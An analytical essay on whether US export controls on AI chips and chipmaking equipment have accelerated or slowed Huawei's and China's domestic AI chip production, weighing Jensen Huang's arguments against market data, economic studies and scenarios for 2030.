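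Huang repeated his position on Huawei in prepared remarks for a closed-door House interview on 1 December, saying that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) also quotes his warning against repeating the "mistake we made with 5G". In his written testimony to the Senate two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he didn't mention Huawei. He made the broader claim that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

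Huang changed his position on smuggling. In December 2025 he joked at CSIS that he would love to see someone smuggle a two-ton Nvidia system. A year later he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He also wrote that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. The House committees' own summary, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), lists an admission that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules. Smuggling weakens the argument that the controls speed up China's own hardware, because smuggled Nvidia chips also compete with Huawei's, so the controls protect Huawei in only part of the Chinese market.

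### Revenue from a protected market

The simplest reason to think the controls help Huawei is that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips buy Ascends instead, and Huawei spends the revenue on better chips. Huawei already spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, according to a *New York Times* interview with its founder, Ren Zhengfei, described in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026).

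The main reply is that Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make. If so, keeping Nvidia out doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei sells, because its new customers have to wait. Letting Nvidia in would shorten the wait, and Huawei would still sell all its chips.

The 2026 shortage supports this reply. The price of the 950DT rose by 60%, and buyers faced waits of more than a year. Memory was the main limit on production, and another Chinese customer does not increase its supply.

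But the reply doesn't account for the price rise. A company that can't sell more chips can still charge more for each one. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes 320,000 950DTs in 2026 and that each costs $20,000. The 60% increase would add $3.8 billion in revenue from those chips if $20,000 was the price before the increase, or $2.4 billion if it was the price after. That is roughly 9 to 14% of Huawei's research budget.

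That is probably the most the chip controls contributed through the 950DT's price. Some of the increase may have gone to memory suppliers, and some would have happened anyway because demand for AI chips has grown everywhere. Nvidia would also have to sell large numbers of chips in China to bring the price of an Ascend back down.

A shortage also makes investment safer. A company building a memory plant has to commit billions of dollars years before it sells anything, and its biggest fear is that a better foreign product will take its customers in the meantime. With Nvidia gone and Huawei's customers waiting, a Chinese memory maker can be fairly confident that someone will buy whatever it produces. This argument seems stronger than the one about current sales because it applies to memory, which Huawei is short of. But the effect is slow, and it depends on the memory maker getting the machines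 to fill its plant.

### Developers who leave CUDA

Nvidia's customers stay partly because of its CUDA software. Huang said at CSIS that Nvidia had 25 years to build tools and relationships around its chips before it had much competition. He also said that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argued that if they can't use Nvidia's chips, they will build a complete set of Chinese technology to replace Nvidia's.

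CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, would improve as more developers used it. A developer who moves a model to Huawei's Ascend chips finds operations that are slow or missing, and reports them or writes replacements. Huawei adds the fixes, so the next developer has less work to do. Developers who stay on CUDA help improve Nvidia's software in the same way.

The shortage of Huawei's chips also works against this, since developers can't practise on chips they don't have. Many still have access to Nvidia's. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). In November 2026 the US moved to restrict this kind of access, which would reduce the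 computing power available to Chinese companies. It would also give their developers a stronger reason to learn CANN, which strengthens this part of Huang's argument.

Developing software for Ascends also takes far fewer chips than supplying Huawei's customers. Once someone has written a fast version of an operation, every Ascend can use it, so a few capable customers may be enough to develop the software. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascends, but Stan notes that it has worked with Huawei to adapt its models to the chips. The chip shortage is a weaker objection to this part of the acceleration argument than to the others.

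Huawei sees another way around CUDA. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. He said its advantage would come from running any model in the world efficiently on its chips, and that rapid changes in AI could weaken CUDA's hold. If Guo is right, Huang's case for selling to China becomes weaker, because developers could easily switch to Ascend whenever Huawei has enough chips, even after years of using Nvidia's.

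### Buyers who stop relying on America

A company that has lost access to a supplier once has good reason to look for another, even if the original supplier comes back. Beijing has the same reason on a larger scale. According to the Associated Press, this worked against Nvidia in 2026, because China's government had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Huang persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H200.

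However, the chip controls can't have started China's campaign to replace foreign technology, which was already under way. Beijing's orders to government offices and state firms date from around 2020, before Washington first restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. The US had blacklisted Huawei by the time Beijing gave those orders, so American policy may still have played a part.

Selling more chips now probably wouldn't undo the effect either. Huang joked in 2025 that Nvidia might be the first company to be banned by both the US and China. Nvidia has since reported that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling the full number of H200s it had licences for, and that the H200s it did ship to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to EconoTimes.

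Beijing can therefore protect Huawei whatever Washington does. It can let in enough Nvidia chips to meet the demand that Huawei can't, then reduce the number as Huawei's production grows. These sales would give China more computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Huang's policy would slow Huawei down only if Beijing let Nvidia compete for orders that Huawei could fill.

### Exports of Chinese hardware

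Huang's largest claim, which he made to CSIS, is that once China has built a complete set of AI technology, it will export it to the rest of the world as quickly as it can. His example is 5G mobile networks. By his account, policy isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. It used them to reach a large scale, then sold its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. Those customers built services on Huawei's networks, which made the networks hard to replace.

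The comparison with 5G is useful but leaves out how Huawei got its chips. While Huawei was building its early lead in 5G, TSMC still made Huawei's most advanced chips, and Huawei could order as many as it could sell. It has no such supplier for the Ascend. Customers in China already wait more than a year for Ascends, so any that Huawei exports reduce the supply for Chinese companies.

A large export business looks even less likely in the near future because Huawei's total output is a few percent of Nvidia's, even in McGuire's high case. Beijing might still send some systems abroad for political reasons, and a small country doesn't need many. The risk Huang describes would grow if Chinese production began to exceed demand at home, but none of the forecasts for the next two years shows that happening.

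### Why chipmaking machines are different

All of these arguments apply more to the controls on chips than to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit how many working chips SMIC can make and how much memory CXMT can supply. More revenue or more willing customers help Huawei only if its suppliers can make the chips.

The acceleration argument partly applies to the equipment controls. When SMIC can't buy American or Dutch machines, it buys Chinese ones, so Chinese toolmakers gain revenue and experience, as Huawei does from the chip controls. But a chipmaker loses production while it waits for the replacements to work. And the best lithography machines are much harder to replace than an Nvidia chip, since only one company makes them.

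The main reply to Huang also depends on the equipment and memory controls. Huawei can't make enough chips to gain many sales from Nvidia's absence, partly because it and its suppliers lack foreign machines and memory. If Washington relaxed those controls and kept the chip controls, Huawei would have both a protected market and the means to supply it, and Huang's warning would be much more convincing. So someone can accept most of what Huang says about chips and still want tight controls on machines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that the equipment controls were crucial to America's lead, ABC News reported.

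Huawei's leaders have thanked America for its restrictions, but that doesn't settle the matter in Huang's favour. Ren asked the *New York Times* to pass on his thanks to Trump, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, credited the bans with letting China's chip supply chain grow, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*. Both men were talking mainly about how Huawei lost its suppliers and had to find or develop new ones, and neither was describing the benefits of Nvidia's absence. They also have an obvious reason to present the sanctions as a failure, since that makes further sanctions look pointless.

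### The case against selling

McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The case for selling chips to China rests on the fear of a powerful Chinese rival, and he thinks Huawei's own plans don't support that fear. He argues that Huawei is not about to take over the world market, because its next chip is weaker than its last one and its output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's.

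Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is more concerned with what China would do with the chips. In July 2026 he wrote that America should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. According to EconoTimes, he worries that such sales would speed up AI development in China.

Amodei and Huang disagree partly because Huang cares most about whose technology the world uses, while Amodei cares most about how much computing power China has. Selling chips to China can serve Huang's goal while working against Amodei's. By Epoch's estimates, Nvidia could match the computing power of everything Huawei makes in 2026 with less than 4% of its own output. Selling that much to China would somewhat weaken Huawei's hold on its customers, but it would also double the new computing power that Chinese companies could get from the two firms combined. To justify the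 sales on Amodei's terms, Huang would have to show that the controls will eventually add more computing power to Chinese production than they now keep out of China. He has not given such an estimate in his public arguments.

Both men's companies have money at stake. Nvidia earns little in China now, but a $50 billion market would matter even to a company its size, and Huang has said that sales abroad help pay for its research. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 and said he didn't consider him an objective source on the question. Anthropic's models compete with those of Chinese companies that would use the extra chips. It also buys large amounts of computing power, so it could benefit if fewer chips went to China. McGuire works for a think tank and has no comparable business interest.

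## Have the controls sped up or slowed China's AI chips?

Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing the chips China makes now with the chips it would be making without them. Nobody can observe the second case, and it depends on which control is removed. Without the chip controls, Huawei would face Nvidia's best products at home, while SMIC would be just as short of chipmaking machines. Without the equipment controls, SMIC could have bought many more machines, perhaps including EUV. If Washington had never cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei would probably sell far better AI chips than it does now, but TSMC would make them in Taiwan and SMIC would have had less reason to develop 7 nm production.

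The foundry ban therefore probably made Huawei's chips worse while moving more of their production to China. Whether that sped China up depends on whether the goal is better chips or domestic production. China can also spend more on research and produce more chips every year while falling further behind Nvidia.

Other industries give a rough idea of how China develops without such controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses solar panels and electric cars as examples. Tesla helped build up China's electric-car suppliers, which now also supply Tesla's competitors, and many of its early Chinese employees reportedly moved to Chinese rivals. So a foreign leader's presence can also speed up local competitors. CSIS doesn't claim that controls would certainly have prevented this. The comparison with Nvidia is also loose, because Tesla builds cars in China while Nvidia's chips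 come from Taiwan, so Chinese manufacturers learn much less from Nvidia's sales there.

### What Beijing had already started

Beijing began building up its chip industry before the controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and a year later launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to become a leader in high-tech manufacturing. The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, cites an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, that the state's chip spending from 2014 to 2030 comes to well over $150 billion.

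China's capacity to make older kinds of chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The controls mostly didn't cover these chips, so they probably explain little of that growth, though CSIS notes that some Chinese buyers switched to domestic chips in case new controls cut off their supply.

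Beijing added a second round to the chip fund in 2019 and a third, about as large as the first two combined, in 2024. In early 2025 China's total chip investment fell slightly, but its spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%, The Cipher Brief reports. The controls are a likely reason for the shift, though some of the money may have been spent on stockpiling foreign machines.

Huawei's research budget also rose, but it grew more slowly after the company was blacklisted in 2019 than before, which doesn't fit the acceleration argument. According to figures in Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025), the budget grew about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, from 59.6 billion yuan to 101.5 billion. It jumped by 30% in 2019, possibly in response to the blacklisting, then grew only 7% a year to reach 161.5 billion in 2022. Even including the 2019 jump, growth from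 2018 to 2022 averaged 12% a year. Growth probably slowed because the sanctions also cut Huawei's sales. Huawei may still have moved money from other projects into chips.

### What happened when Nvidia could sell again

If Nvidia's absence from the Chinese market drives China's effort to build its own AI chips, that effort should weaken when Nvidia returns. The US has changed its export policy often enough to allow a rough test of this.

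In 2024 Nvidia could legally sell China the H20, a slower chip it had designed for that market after the October 2023 rules. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei sent out samples of its 950PR chip in January 2026. AI chips take years to develop, so Huawei had probably started on the 950 while Nvidia still led the market. Nvidia's sales evidently didn't stop that work, but Huawei had reason to continue because it had already lost access to TSMC and could not rely on American goodwill.

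Washington barred H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. The ban alarmed Beijing, and officials began pushing companies towards Chinese chips, as the Russian site ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). The push had already begun when Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025.

Beijing has alternated between blocking Nvidia's chips and allowing them in since mid-2025, according to a Heritage Foundation commentary by Jeff Smith, summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). Smith thinks Beijing wants to get rid of Nvidia eventually but can't do without it yet. Huawei wants the American chips kept out, while Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek urgently need them.

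The H200 approval had little effect at first. Tom's Hardware reported that several months into 2026, Nvidia had not shipped any of the chips. Washington required Chinese buyers to use them inside China, while Beijing had told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each bought about 10,000 H200s.

Beijing also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report of 5 November cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so those chips equal about 600,000 H100s. Despite a shortage, Beijing was willing to go without that computing power, at least for a while, though it equals roughly two thirds of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

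These episodes partly support Huang. The H20 ban seems to have hardened Beijing's policy, and Beijing did not relax it after the US lifted the ban. But the episodes are a poor test of what large sales would do now, because few H200s reached Chinese companies. If 600,000 had, some of those companies might have put less work into Huawei's software.

That work has begun to produce results. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Ascend chips and CANN. DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or its American rival AMD, Tom's Hardware reports, and demand for the 950PR pushed the chip's price up by about 20%. This is real progress for DeepSeek, which had earlier failed to train R2 on Ascends, although its reported work with Huawei concerned running V4, which is easier than training it. Some other signs of CANN's growth are less reliable. Tom's Hardware says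 CANN has more than four million developers, but Huawei counts only 5,200 as active each month.

### Market shares and Huawei's revenue

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market range from zero to more than half, mainly because they cover different periods.

| Figure | Period | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has 66% | 2024 | Bernstein's estimate for the year |
| Nvidia has 55% | 2025 | Estimate for the year by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm |
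| Chinese suppliers have about 50% | 2026 | Forecast for high-end chips that the research firm TrendForce made in December 2025 |
| Nvidia has "zero" | First half of 2026 | Huang's description of Nvidia's position at the time |
| Huawei outsells Nvidia | September 2026 | Huawei's claim, from its own data |

Nvidia could sell the H20 for part of 2025, so a 55% share for that year is consistent with almost no sales in early 2026. Huawei's claim is also plausible, since it faced little official competition from Nvidia by then. However, Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. TrendForce made its forecast when Nvidia seemed about to return.

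Huang's "zero" is a misleading guide to which chips Chinese companies use. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American chips provide almost two thirds of the computing power available to China. EconoTimes reports that the institute attributes 18% of the total to legal purchases, 22% to smuggling and 23% to renting data centres abroad. If rented computing power is excluded, the American share is still about 52%. That share includes chips bought in earlier years, so it changes more slowly than sales do.

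Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI-chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and that Huawei expects about $12 billion in 2026 based on orders it has received, which would be 60% growth. The combined computing power of its chips seems to be growing at the same rate. The 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted in 2025 equal about 550,000 H100s, and Epoch expects the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. Nvidia's output is growing faster, so Huawei is still falling further behind.

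Growth looks much faster if we count only chips with Chinese-made dies. TSMC could have made nearly all the dies in Huawei's 2025 shipments. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, equivalent to about 550,000 H100s, probably with dies from SMIC. Production using Chinese-made dies would then rise from almost nothing to match Huawei's total 2025 output within a year. This is good evidence that losing TSMC forced Huawei to develop Chinese manufacturing. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the chip controls, because Huawei would have needed a new foundry even if Nvidia had stayed in the Chinese market.

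### Studies of the companies under controls

Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without controls by comparing affected Chinese companies with similar ones that escaped. They subtract the change in the second group from the change in the first:

effect = (after − before, affected companies) − (after − before, unaffected companies)

This removes anything that changed for both groups, such as a national boom in patents. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

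The strongest evidence that export controls speed up China's own technology comes from an earlier set of controls. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses, after a review that removed 18 of the 77 product categories on the draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the removed ones. The first group's imports of the restricted products from the US fell by about 90%, and purchases from other countries did not make up the loss. These companies' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%.

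The effect on Chinese suppliers was larger. Companies that had sold the restricted products to affected customers filed more than four times as many related patents as before. Something similar may be happening to Chinese makers of chip tools and memory.

This result may not hold for AI chips. Officials removed products partly because they mattered less to the military or because China could get them elsewhere, so the two groups of companies may have differed from the start. The 2007 rule was also much narrower than today's controls. And a Chinese toolmaker could file four times as many patent applications without getting close to building machines that SMIC could use in place of ASML's.

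Studies of the Entity List, the blacklist that includes Huawei, give less support to Huang's view. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) compared 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones, using patents up to 2021. Listing reduced the number and quality of a company's patents. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors, and companies with many patents saw smaller declines. Huawei has very many patents, so the average result probably overstates its losses.

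Several other studies found that listed companies did more research relative to their size. Hayakawa and Yang offer a simple explanation. Using data from 2015 to 2022, they found that the companies' total assets fell, while their research spending did not change significantly. If a company with assets of 100 and a research budget of 5 kept the same budget while its assets fell to 64, its research spending would rise from 5% to 7.8% of its assets.

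That 36% fall matches the average effect of listing on companies' assets in Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa's *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), a study from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Revenue fell by 58% and employment by 33%, though listing did not, on average, drive companies out of business. The data don't show whether some of the lost business moved to new companies that the listed ones set up to avoid the controls. State support also reduced the harm. Hayakawa and Yang found that the companies facing the strictest licensing policy received more subsidies, so the money came from Beijing's response to the controls and not from a protected market.

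The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to sanctioned ones, but fell in the fields that use it. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that blacklisted companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. Suppliers from other countries that already sold to the blacklisted companies also earned more. The affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value.

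Chinese chipmakers can replace American equipment with equipment from other countries, which makes it harder to credit the controls with making China self-sufficient. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, European Commission, 2026) reports that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose after the US imposed controls alone. A Chinese chipmaker that buys a Japanese machine instead of an American one keeps production going without helping a Chinese toolmaker.

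In September 2026 several outlets covered a report that the restrictions had helped China remove weak points in its supply chain. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) summarises the figures, which came from Morgan Stanley by way of the *South China Morning Post*. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 aimed to replace a foreign technology that China depends on, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. The figures show where investors' money is going, but not whether the companies' products work or how many would have listed anyway under Beijing's existing plans.

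### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally get around the chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that stops data centres outside the US from supplying Chinese customers with significant computing power without a licence. It took effect three days later. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

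A lot of computing power is at stake. Chinese companies rent about 30% of their computing power, according to Hutong Research, or 23%, according to the Institute for Progress. Before the rule, the Institute expected rented capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of about 1.8 million is roughly twice Huawei's expected output for 2026.

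Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the company's next generation of AI models could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said Alibaba might reduce its long-term target for new data centres. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

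These companies will now want more Chinese chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch. But Huawei already had more orders than it could fill, and SMIC is running at 98% of capacity. An Ascend takes about eight months from the start of a wafer to the finished package, by JP Morgan's estimate, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. So for at least the first year, the rule is likely to take more computing power away from Chinese companies than it adds to Chinese production.

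### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, has made longer-term estimates comparing the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers, and the US has 6 times as much computing power in 2027. In the second, Washington strictly enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the US has 12 times as much.

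| US lead in computing power | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Chinese production makes a large difference in both scenarios, and a much larger one under strict enforcement, when Chinese companies have few other sources. Rhodium doesn't assume that enforcement itself would make Chinese production grow faster.

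The acceleration argument says that enforcing the controls would make Chinese chip production grow faster. Suppose enforcement were the entire reason that production grew quickly instead of slowly. The comparison would then be between slow growth with a deal and fast growth with enforcement, and the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times in both cases. Even on this assumption, which is very generous to the argument, China would only break even in 2030, after several years with less computing power than it would have had under a deal.

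Huang could reply that China would then enter the 2030s with a much larger chip industry, which might matter more than its total computing power in 2030. That is a fair point, but it depends on whether SMIC and the memory makers can expand. SMIC aims to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. The equipment controls could still prevent that expansion, and Huawei would need far more HBM to turn the extra wafers into its best chips.

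Rhodium thinks US policy will most likely fall between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Meanwhile, Beijing would continue to replace American technology.
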